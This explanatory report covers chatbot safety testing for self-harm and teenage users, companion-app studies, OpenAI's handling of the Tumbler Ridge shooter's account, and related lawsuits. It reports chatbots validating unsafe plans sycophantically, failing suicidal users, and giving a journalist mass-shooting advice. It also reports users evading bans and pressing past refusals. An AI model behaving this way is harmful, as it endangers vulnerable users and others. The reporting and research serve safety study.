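| Main contexts tested | Self-harm, mental health, emotional reliance; six categories for under-18s | Suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, child safety |
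| Length | Mostly long conversations, including some where the danger emerges gradually | Separate tests of single requests and of conversations over several turns |
| Check for excessive refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Response to a recent decline on self-harm | Released GPT-5.6 Sol after checking live replies | Changed the system prompt of its own chat service |

The headings in one of Anthropic's cards list two kinds of mental health tests, one for suicide and self-harm and one for disordered eating, and list child safety separately. They don't include emotional reliance, which OpenAI made a standard test after the events of 2025. Developers who have read the same news can thus reach different lists of high-stakes contexts.

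Longer tests can reveal problems that the standard ones miss. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934 on OpenAI's standard self-harm test, almost the same as the 0.937 of the model OpenAI had released in June. But Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated long conversations. OpenAI runs all its safety tests with these models set to their lowest level of reasoning, because most people use them that way. The results are therefore more relevant to ordinary users than results from the models at their best would be.

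Cases in which one of these tests stopped a launch are still hard to find. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It says that changes to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, largely dealt with this and with weaknesses in child safety. That is a quick and reasonable fix for claude.ai users, but other companies that build products on Anthropic's models write their own system prompts, so their users would not necessarily benefit.

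Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026, and Anthropic found it comparable to its predecessor on users' wellbeing and child safety. But when a user wanted to make a risky activity less dangerous, its replies over several turns tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable.

### How chatbots treat simulated teenagers

Outside researchers have less data than developers, but they can run the same test on many companies' models and publish results that a company might prefer to leave out. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other families. The researchers, from the evaluation company Vals AI and Stanford University, tested the models through APIs, not in the finished apps that teenagers use.

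Twelve clinicians helped design the study and wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. The researchers expanded these into 983 versions that vary the teenager's behavior. When a chatbot suggests telling a parent, for instance, the teenager agrees in one version and declines in another, while everything before that point stays the same. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. Another, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the chatbot on whichever of 22 safety criteria applied. Fourteen of the criteria concerned acute harm such as suicide, abuse and psychosis, six concerned medical and therapeutic limits, and two concerned romance and emotional dependence.

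The researchers ran 32,555 conversations, about half of them with an added system prompt based on OpenAI's under-18 principles. The prompt included the user's age range, an instruction to put safety first, and warnings against romantic role-play and emotional dependence. It cut the overall failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 per cent and lowered the rate for every chatbot. Without it, the chatbots' failure rates ranged from 14.0 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With it, they ranged from 7.5 per cent for one version of Meta's Muse Spark to 43.6 per cent for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

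These rates are higher than the failure rate for individual conversations, because a chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any of about nine versions of that scenario. In the matched conversations where a chatbot offered outside help, the failure rate without the prompt was 19.9 per cent when the teenager accepted and 23.7 per cent when the teenager declined. Both results are still poor, but they are well below 43 per cent.

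The prompt reduced failures on emotional dependence from 54 to 15 per cent, although many of the improved replies were only partly adequate. On romantic or sexual boundaries, the rate fell from 26 to 5 per cent. But chatbots still missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52 per cent of cases, with or without the prompt, and still failed to respond properly to recent self-harm in close to 75 per cent. Telling a model what to avoid seems to work much better than telling it to notice something a teenager has only hinted at. If the family's account is right, Mathias Habib's early questions about Stoicism were such a hint.

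The chatbots also failed more often when the teenager persisted. When the teenager used emotional pressure after a refusal, failure rates without the prompt rose by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse, 11.8 on diagnosing mental illness and 9.7 on medication advice. The prompt reduced these increases but did not eliminate them. When the teenager turned down outside help, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt and 1.6 with it.

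Some chatbots save the reasoning they write before a reply, so the researchers could look for where replies went wrong. The grader failed 66 per cent of replies when the reasoning missed the risk, 58 per cent when it noticed the risk but did not plan everything the criterion required, and 14 per cent when it included a full plan. Cases with a full plan may have been easier, so these numbers do not prove that better planning would prevent the other failures.

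The study's main weakness is that no teenagers took part. Clinicians found the simulated teenagers realistic, but they checked only a small share of the conversations. The automated grader matched the clinicians' majority view on 91 per cent of 612 judgments, though most of those were about whether a criterion applied. On 58 judgments of how good a reply was, agreement was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This level of agreement is good enough to trust large differences in scores, such as the one between emotional dependence and indirect suicide risk, but not to rank chatbots with similar scores.

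### Companion apps in a suicidal crisis

SAFE-Teen does not cover the companion apps involved in the earliest lawsuits. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares Character.AI and Replika with four general chatbots. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The team created six simulated users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, and tested each at two stages of a crisis, thinking about suicide and planning it. They tested three Character.AI characters and the other five products, for a total of eight set-ups. They ran 120 conversations of 20 turns on each set-up, 960 in all.

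An automated grader, GPT-5.4, marked nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including encouraging a harmful act, validating a harmful belief and taking the place of professional care. The researchers measured sustained harm as the share of conversations with at least five such marks.

| Product | Conversations with five or more marks for harm |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
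| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

One reply can receive several marks, so five marks do not necessarily mean five bad replies, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to result from counting alone. Companion apps often responded warmly, but when users were thinking about suicide, the apps directed them to crisis help far less often than general chatbots did (5.4 against 82.9 per cent).

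Grok's result is a reason not to treat companion apps as a separate category. It recognised the crisis in 85 per cent of conversations, yet showed sustained harm in nearly as many. At the planning stage, it showed sustained harm in every conversation. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3 per cent at the first stage to 10.0 per cent at the second, perhaps because its training covers explicit plans best.

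Liao, Lim and colleagues call the harm in companion apps "structural", but they also say their data cannot separate the effects of training, system prompts and product design. Six experts reviewed and broadly approved the definitions used by the grader, GPT-5.4, but this does not show that it applied them correctly to the conversations. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as one of the best-scoring products. Because Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended chat, the results for its teenage users show what a child who got past the age check might encounter, not a service the company meant to offer.

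In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika using nine simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, eating disorders or "incel" beliefs (the resentful ideology of some men who cannot find a partner). They collected 1,674 exchanges over 25 risky scenarios and judged 15.2 per cent of Replika's replies harmful. When they repeated the test on Character.AI, the figure was 35.7 per cent.

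Replika was rarely hostile. About 91 per cent of its replies supported or echoed what the user had just said, a form of sycophancy that offers emotional support instead of praise. Such replies are harmless when someone talks about a hobby, but when users announced a plan to do something unsafe, 72 per cent of the supportive replies were harmful.

Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, but more than half its replies were harmful in three of the four scenarios about eating disorders. One explanation is that the company had added protections for suicidal users and neglected eating disorders, which produce fewer headlines. But each scenario seems to have involved only about 30 replies, so the lack of harmful replies in the suicide scenario could be luck. The automated grader also disagreed with human judges on 13 per cent of the replies they checked, a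 large error when only 15 per cent of replies count as harmful.

One of the two studies found almost no harm from Replika in conversations about suicide, while the other found sustained harm in 76.7 per cent of them. The results differ partly because Juneja and Lomidze judged single replies as harmful or not, whereas the Singapore team added up nine kinds of fault over a whole conversation. The Singapore team also included users who were planning suicide, and Replika's average number of faults tripled at that stage. Replika may also have changed between the studies. A company could truthfully quote either result, so a safety figure is hard to interpret without the test's definition of harm.

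### What longer tests can and cannot prove

Conversations with companion chatbots can last for months, and no test runs nearly that long, but *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a few extra turns. Ten language models played companions to simulated users who pressed them towards a particular kind of harm, such as manipulation, control or encouragement of self-harm. Each model faced 1,300 settings at each of four conversation lengths.

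On average, 9.80 per cent of conversations were unsafe after one turn, 19.71 per cent after three, 25.08 per cent after five and 28.14 per cent after seven. Only 16 per cent of the unsafe seven-turn conversations first became unsafe in the opening reply, so a developer who tested only single replies would have missed most of them.

These figures don't prove that the models deteriorate as a conversation goes on, because a longer conversation also gives a model more chances to fail. If every reply independently had a 9.80 per cent chance of being unsafe, about 51 per cent of seven-turn conversations would contain a failure (1 − 0.902⁷), compared with the 28 per cent observed. The same calculation gives too high a figure for nine of the ten models individually. The failures seem to cluster in settings that a model handles badly from early on. Drift may well be a serious problem over hundreds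 of messages, as OpenAI has said, but a seven-turn test is too short to show whether it is.

### Following a policy and helping a person

Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the safest models in *CompanionSafe*, with an average unsafe rate of 6.70 per cent, but it had the highest failure rate in SAFE-Teen without the added prompt. Differences in users and settings may explain part of this. The tests also reward different behaviour, so a polite, passive chatbot could do well on *CompanionSafe* and badly on SAFE-Teen. *CompanionSafe* passes a model if it avoids the harmful behaviour it is being pushed towards. Many of the SAFE-Teen criteria require it to act, for example by asking about immediate danger or helping a teenager find an adult to talk to.

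SAFE-Teen's standard is closer to what a worried parent would want, but it also measures whether a chatbot follows a rule. When a chatbot identified a risk in its reasoning but skipped or delayed a required step, it was almost always because the teenager had already refused help. The grader failed 68 per cent of those replies. Clinicians helped write the criteria, so their view that a chatbot should keep trying deserves weight. But a teenager who has just refused help may close the app if the chatbot insists, and then have nobody talking to them. The transcripts cannot show which approach keeps more teenagers safe, because no real teenagers took part.

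OpenAI's example of a good reply raises a similar doubt. A user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model praises human company, says it wants to add to what people offer rather than replace it, and then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier. The reply follows the policy on emotional reliance, and the question may well lead the user to think about the answer, but it also invites them to send the chatbot another message.

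Measuring benefit would mean finding out whether people later called a crisis line, told a friend, slept, or came back in a worse state. OpenAI already compares models on live users, so it could ask willing participants some of these questions. But at OpenAI's estimated rate, only about 1,500 people in a one-week trial of a million users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 750 for each of two models. That could be enough to compare how many people opened a link to a crisis line, but it would be far too few to tell whether either model prevented a death.

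## How did the Tumbler Ridge shooting make violence and police referral a priority?

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over violent content and decided not to tell the police.

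OpenAI already treated violence as a high-stakes context. It had monitoring software, human reviewers and a rule for reporting users to the police, which together put the company at level 5 on the scale of commitment. In the Raine case, OpenAI's software allegedly flagged hundreds of messages and no one acted on them. In Van Rootselaar's case, employees read the flagged messages and argued about what to do, so the failure was in how the company responded to a warning it had seen.

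### From the ban to the apology

OpenAI's software flagged the account in June 2025, after Van Rootselaar spent several days describing scenarios involving gun violence. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated the case. Some thought the messages might signal real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

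Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones (2026) that the ban looked like an attempt to limit OpenAI's own risk: "Better to cut ties and have the person go use some alternative chatbot." That may be unfair to OpenAI, which could hardly have left the first account open. But because OpenAI banned her without reporting her to the police, the only remaining monitoring was a detection system that she had evaded.

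Two days after the shooting, OpenAI began contacting Canada's national police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The public learned of the ban about a week later from the Journal's report, and OpenAI confirmed it to other outlets, including Bloomberg, in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Canadian ministers then summoned OpenAI's safety team, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). They met on Tuesday 24 February, and that Thursday the company sent the government a letter listing changes. OpenAI had by then known of its connection to the shooter for two weeks, so the press report and the ministers' summons probably determined when it made these commitments.

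Sam Altman apologised in a letter dated 23 April, which Tumbler RidgeLines (2026), a local news site, published the next day. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". He had promised the apology a month earlier to the town's mayor and to David Eby, the premier of British Columbia. Altman did not say that the case had met OpenAI's criteria in June 2025, or that a report would have prevented the shooting.

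### The referral threshold and its revision

A referral threshold is the level of apparent danger at which a company reports a user to the police. In the letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explains how the company applied its threshold in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Software sent the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to involve the police. OpenAI concluded that she had broken the rules but found no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral.

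A company spokeswoman gave the Journal a slightly different standard, which was a credible and imminent *risk* of serious physical harm to others. A standard based on planning is harder to meet, because someone can be dangerous without describing a plan.

The word "imminent" is also hard to apply here. If Van Rootselaar was unlikely to attack anyone in the days after the June review, OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly. The problem would then have been the rule, because it did not suit a person who might dwell on violence for months before acting.

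But the reviewers may have had more specific evidence. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a September report by Mother Jones that OpenAI banned the account over talk of attacking a famous shopping mall. If that is right, she had named a real target, though not the one she later attacked, and OpenAI's decision would be harder to defend even if she was only fantasising.

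O'Leary's letter combines changes that OpenAI said it had already made with promises of further work.

| Part of the process | Change described in the letter | Status on 26 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a referral | A case can qualify even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing | In force |
| Difficult cases | Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess them | In force |
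| Contact with police | Direct points of contact with Canadian forces | Promised |
| Banned users who return | Better detection, with priority for the most dangerous | Promised |
| Automated detection | Periodic checks of the level at which software flags possible violence | Promised |
| Replies to people in distress | More referrals to local helplines | Promised |

OpenAI mainly changed the evidence it required. Two months later, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still set the threshold at "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but the same words now covered cases that would not have qualified before. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not published its detailed criteria, and the company made the statement knowing how the case had ended.

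O'Leary also wrote in the letter that experts had helped to refine the criteria "several months ago", which would be before the attack. Rather than causing the revision, the shooting may therefore have drawn public attention to it and prompted new promises.

If so, OpenAI had both a record of Van Rootselaar's account and criteria that would have covered her before she attacked the school. O'Leary did not say whether anyone had applied the new criteria to users the company had already banned. Checking the banned accounts would have taken far less work than searching all of ChatGPT's traffic again, because there were far fewer of them and reviewers had already examined some.

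OpenAI described its current process in April. Reviewers read the flagged messages together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate the case to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to rate the danger. OpenAI tells the police only about cases that reach its threshold, and it does not report most bans for violence.

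The process may not work as well for people who use ChatGPT through an employer. An industry source told Mother Jones that AI companies often sell business accounts by promising to look at customers' conversations only in exceptional circumstances. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but the source called them "a total blind spot". More than 9 million people had such accounts with OpenAI. A threat-assessment specialist who had seen about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots said most concerned possible violence at work.

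### The lawsuits and OpenAI's defence

Families of seven people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April. According to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), they mainly allege that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police and that GPT-4o was a defective product, designed to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate" violent thoughts instead of challenging them. OpenAI replied that it had a "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools for violence and had already strengthened its safeguards.

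Thirty people who had been at the school filed further suits on 2 September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying the company had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the school district then brought their own case, which seeks to have OpenAI help pay for a new school and make ChatGPT safer.

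The September complaints contain the most serious allegation about OpenAI's internal decision. The plaintiffs say the company's investigators judged Van Rootselaar a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP. They allege that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators, and that Altman approved the decision. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand.

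Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision, in a statement to Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. He said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations plays no part in such decisions.

Kwon's denial is about who made the decision and why, so it does not contradict the Journal's report that some employees wanted to alert the police. That report appeared before any of these suits and is better evidence of an internal disagreement than the complaints are. But "some employees" may not mean the whole team of investigators, and the Journal did not say that Lehane or public relations made the decision.

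The remedy depends on which account is right, as in the dispute over warnings before the GPT-4o update. More flexible criteria would help if reviewers followed a rule that was too strict, but trained investigators would need more independence if executives overruled them.

British Columbia's complaint also uses OpenAI's published documents against it. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province says OpenAI instructed ChatGPT in the Model Spec to "assume best intentions" and did not add a firm rule against assisting violence until December 2025. The province also cites OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the United States and the European Union, which already allowed the company to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. That policy therefore allowed OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar but did not require it to.

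OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports the company's view that the cases involve local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. In November, OpenAI responded to the substance of the suits, which by then numbered 41. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), its main arguments were that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, and that OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff had invoked California psychotherapists' duty to protect people a patient threatens, and OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist.

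OpenAI also told the court that Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT had fallen from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November. None of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This helps OpenAI argue that it could not have foreseen this particular attack, but it helps less on whether the company should have contacted the police in June, because a person can be worth reporting before choosing a target. The fall in use may also mean that ChatGPT influenced her less in the last months, but the number of messages doesn't show what was in them.

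On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's ChatGPT logs secret, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed narrow redactions, including for instructions on making weapons, and the court was due to unseal the documents on 8 December. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The logs could show whether someone reading them in June 2025 should have seen a credible threat, but not who at OpenAI made the decision.

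### Recognising danger that builds over time

On 14 May 2026, two weeks after the first suits, OpenAI announced an update meant to help ChatGPT notice danger that becomes clear only gradually. The April 2025 shooting at Florida State University illustrates the problem, because the accused gunman's reported messages to ChatGPT are alarming together, though none is a threat on its own. According to chat logs obtained by a local television station and described by Mother Jones, he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and asked what happens in court to school shooters and when the student union was busiest.

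OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two changes. First, OpenAI revised its policies and training so that the model interprets a request in light of what the user said earlier in the conversation. For example, the model might normally answer a question about a building's opening hours, but respond more cautiously if the user had earlier talked about hurting people there.

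The second change lets ChatGPT carry information between conversations through "safety summaries", which are short factual notes on earlier messages that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety work writes the summaries, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not as a general memory of the user. Mental health experts, including some in forensic psychology, advised OpenAI on when to create a summary and how long the model should consider it.

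OpenAI tested the update on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and about harm to others, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. It reported only how much that rate improved. The last two columns of the table show the highest rate the model could have had before the update, depending on what OpenAI meant by a percentage improvement.

| Test | Reported improvement | Highest earlier rate if the gain is relative | Highest earlier rate if the gain is in percentage points |
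|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversation: suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Long conversation: harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Across conversations: suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Across conversations: harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

The limits exist because a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. If a rate rose by half, it started at no more than 67 per cent (100/1.5). If it rose by 50 percentage points, it started at no more than 50 per cent. On either reading, the model had failed in more than a quarter of these deliberately hard cases on three of the four tests.

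The figures are relative gains, so they don't show how often the updated model still fails. A relative gain of 50 per cent could take its score from 60 to 90 per cent, or from 20 to 30 per cent. The improvement on harm to others in long conversations may be small because the model already scored high there. The results across conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and other models may have improved by different amounts.

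OpenAI also tested the summaries themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless user as a risk in later conversations. The average doesn't show how often summaries contain serious errors, such as presenting the plot of a novel as the user's own intention. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

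In a single test on 14 April, before the update, a journalist from Mother Jones (2026) pretended to plan a mass shooting. ChatGPT gave the journalist extensive advice over about 20 minutes, until its safeguards stopped the conversation.

The update might not have changed the outcome in Tumbler Ridge. It affects ChatGPT's replies, which the plaintiffs also blame, but OpenAI did not present it as a way to decide whom to report. A summary presumably belongs to one account, so if a banned user opened a second account, ChatGPT would not have the earlier summary there unless OpenAI connected the two.

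The shooting was probably not the only reason for the update, because OpenAI had been working on warning signs that span multiple chats since at least August 2025. The shooting may have raised the priority of violence against others, but OpenAI did not mention it when announcing the update.

### The costs of a lower threshold

A lower referral threshold should reduce the chance that a company overlooks an attacker, but it also means reporting more people who would never hurt anyone. Would-be attackers are so rare that most automated alerts will be false. OpenAI's reviewers have to distinguish a threat from fiction, anger or a cry for help, usually knowing nothing about the user beyond the chats.

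A false report can do harm by sending police to the home of someone already in distress, or by leading them to question a writer about a story. OpenAI told the Journal that it considers privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit could cause a family. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that police often fail to respond properly to the reports they receive.

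It is unclear whether a report would have helped in this case, since there had already been many warnings. Police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns. They had once removed guns and later returned them, though she used other weapons in the attack. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily and had started a fire in 2023.

The same history is also the best argument for reporting her. OpenAI could see what she wrote, but the police knew about the guns, the fire and her time in hospital. Someone who knew all of this might have taken a recent account of violent thoughts much more seriously. Some threat-assessment teams include mental health specialists as well as police officers, and can gather information from several sources before deciding how to intervene. A report to such a team might lead to an offer of treatment instead of an arrest, so the threshold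 for making one could reasonably be lower.

A lower threshold for police referral may also discourage users from confiding in ChatGPT, as alerts to parents might. If a user moves to a chatbot with less monitoring, OpenAI loses both the warning and the chance to calm the person down.

OpenAI's 2025 policy of not reporting self-harm cases to the police limited this risk. But many people who commit mass shootings are also suicidal, so some self-harm cases also involve a danger to others. A reviewer who focuses on a user's suicidal thoughts may miss that danger and decide not to report the user. Reporting every suicidal user who expresses anger would reduce such misses, but it would also refer many people to the police who threaten nobody.

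Better figures would help outsiders judge where the threshold should be. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency government requests for user data. In her letter, O'Leary promised more transparency about reports to the police. The number of violence referrals, and the share that police considered serious, would show how many false alarms OpenAI accepts. Missed attacks are harder to count, because a user whom reviewers dismissed may come to public notice only after hurting someone.

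## How do courts, regulators and legislatures put pressure on developers?

The Tumbler Ridge families want a court to judge a reporting rule that OpenAI wrote for itself. In most suits against chatbot developers, the plaintiffs similarly argue that the company should have expected a particular harm and could have prevented it with some safeguard. How much it should have expected depends on the legal claim.

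### What each claim requires

Tech Policy Press explains that a manufacturer can be strictly liable for the unsafe condition of its product or liable for its own negligent conduct. Plaintiffs usually bring both claims, along with several others. The table is simplified, and the details differ between states.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | What the developer must have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
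| Defective design (strict liability) | A defect in the product caused the harm | The plaintiff need not prove that the company knew of the defect |
| Failure to warn | A proper warning would have prevented the harm | The specific risk, which the company knew or should have known about |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused harm | A general risk to others that it was able to control |
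| Wrongful death | A wrong such as negligence caused a death | Whatever the underlying claim requires |
| Consumer deception | The company misled people or treated them unfairly | Not necessarily any injury, since the claim concerns what people were led to believe |

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued an order in the Character.AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), that illustrates most of these claims. Megan Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son, Sewell Setzer, off the app if she had known its dangers, and the judge found this enough to let her failure-to-warn claim proceed. The judge also allowed her deception claim, which rested on characters that insisted they were real people. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and part of another claim.

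A design claim can turn a whole kind of conversation into a liability risk. The plaintiff identifies the conversation, such as a teenager confiding suicidal thoughts, the features that allegedly made it dangerous, and a safeguard the company could have used. According to Bloomberg Government, the Raine family argues in its complaint that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. Bowen Wan's family makes the same comparison about medication advice.

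Under this argument, a firm limit in one context is evidence that the company could have set one elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, because copied text is easier to recognise than suicidal intent, and refusing to reproduce a song harms a user less than refusing to discuss an illness. But a company that invites health questions can hardly claim that bad medical advice is an unforeseeable risk. IBTimes UK reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and that OpenAI opened a dedicated health service in January 2026.

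### Is a chatbot's reply a product or protected speech?

Character.AI argued that its app was a service rather than a product, and that the First Amendment protected the app's output as speech. The judge rejected the first argument for part of the case and did not decide the second.

On the first argument, the judge separated the app from the ideas it conveyed. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, and plaintiffs who blamed violence on video games have lost product claims for that reason. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app's design had distracted the driver. Garcia could likewise bring product claims over missing age checks, characters' human mannerisms and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content, but not over the ideas in the conversations.

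Judges had already reasoned this way in social media cases, where plaintiffs challenged endless feeds, notifications and weak parental controls. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the Garcia order as extending that approach to a chatbot.

The judge accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive information. But the company still had to show that its output was speech, and at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that it was. She drew on a Supreme Court justice's doubt about whether an AI system given a general instruction is carrying out a person's expressive choice.

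FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free-speech organisation, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory". The law professor Eric Goldman goes further in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that words strung together are plainly speech and that the court should have asked who the speaker was. He also rejects the distinction between an app's defects and its ideas, saying that design is expression and that nobody can discuss a defect without discussing what the app does.

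Goldman's objection to the distinction is stronger for sycophancy than for age checks. A court can decide without reading any chats whether an app checks users' ages, but sycophancy exists only in the replies, even though the developer's training choices produce it. The Garcia order therefore gives clearer guidance on age checks than on the sycophancy at the centre of the GPT-4o suits.

Garcia's settlement ended her case before the judge could return to these questions. OpenAI is now making both arguments again in the Tumbler Ridge suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

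### Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide

In general, a plaintiff must show that the death would probably not have happened without the company's wrongdoing. That is difficult in suicide cases, because many people who confide in a chatbot were in danger before they did so. OpenAI argues that this was true of Adam Raine.

A developer might escape liability for deaths its chatbot caused if the only evidence were statistical. Suppose that in a high-risk group, 10 people in a million would die over some period without a chatbot, and 15 die with one. The chatbot then caused 5 of the 15 deaths, but each family could show only a one-in-three chance that it caused their relative's death, which falls short of "more likely than not". If a chatbot multiplies the risk by *r*, its share of the deaths is (*r* − 1)/*r*, which exceeds one half only when *r* is greater than 2.

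These numbers are invented, and they assume that the chatbot prevents no deaths. In practice, families rely mainly on chat logs, which show what the chatbot told one person shortly before death. A log can make one family's case much stronger than the average, though it cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

The plaintiff must also show that the company had a duty to act. Florida law normally imposes no duty to prevent a suicide unless someone has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does, and the judge found no authority for extending that exception to Character.AI. But she found that Garcia had adequately alleged a broader duty, reasoning that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and was in a position to control it.

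### Duties to people outside the conversation

The estate of Suzanne Adams is suing OpenAI and its business partner, Microsoft, over harm to someone who was not the user. The estate alleges that ChatGPT was a defective product that "validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother", according to Fortune (2025). Such claims have some basis in product law. Florida's Supreme Court, for instance, extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders decades ago.

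A company's duty to report a dangerous user is harder to establish. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejects the comparison with a psychotherapist's duty to warn. The comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions, while OpenAI may have only the messages. But OpenAI's reviewers did read Van Rootselaar's messages, and the plaintiffs say two employees found a credible threat. In the Florida State suit, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

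OpenAI's lack of a licence helps it less in other cases. Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*), and Soelberg's estate makes the same allegation about psychology. If a court agreed, the missing licence would be part of the wrong rather than a defence to it.

### Where the cases stand

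| Proceedings | Plaintiffs | Main complaint | Recent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCCP 5431, California state court | Families and adult users, including the Raines | Dangerous design, especially of GPT-4o | Lawyers expected four suits filed on 14 October 2026 to join |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, federal court in San Francisco | Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate | ChatGPT encouraged the delusions that led to his death | Judge let the case proceed on 13 April 2026 |
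| Tumbler Ridge litigation, federal court in San Francisco | Families, survivors, British Columbia and a school district | Failure to alert police; defective design | Judge ordered most of the chat logs released on 3 December 2026 |
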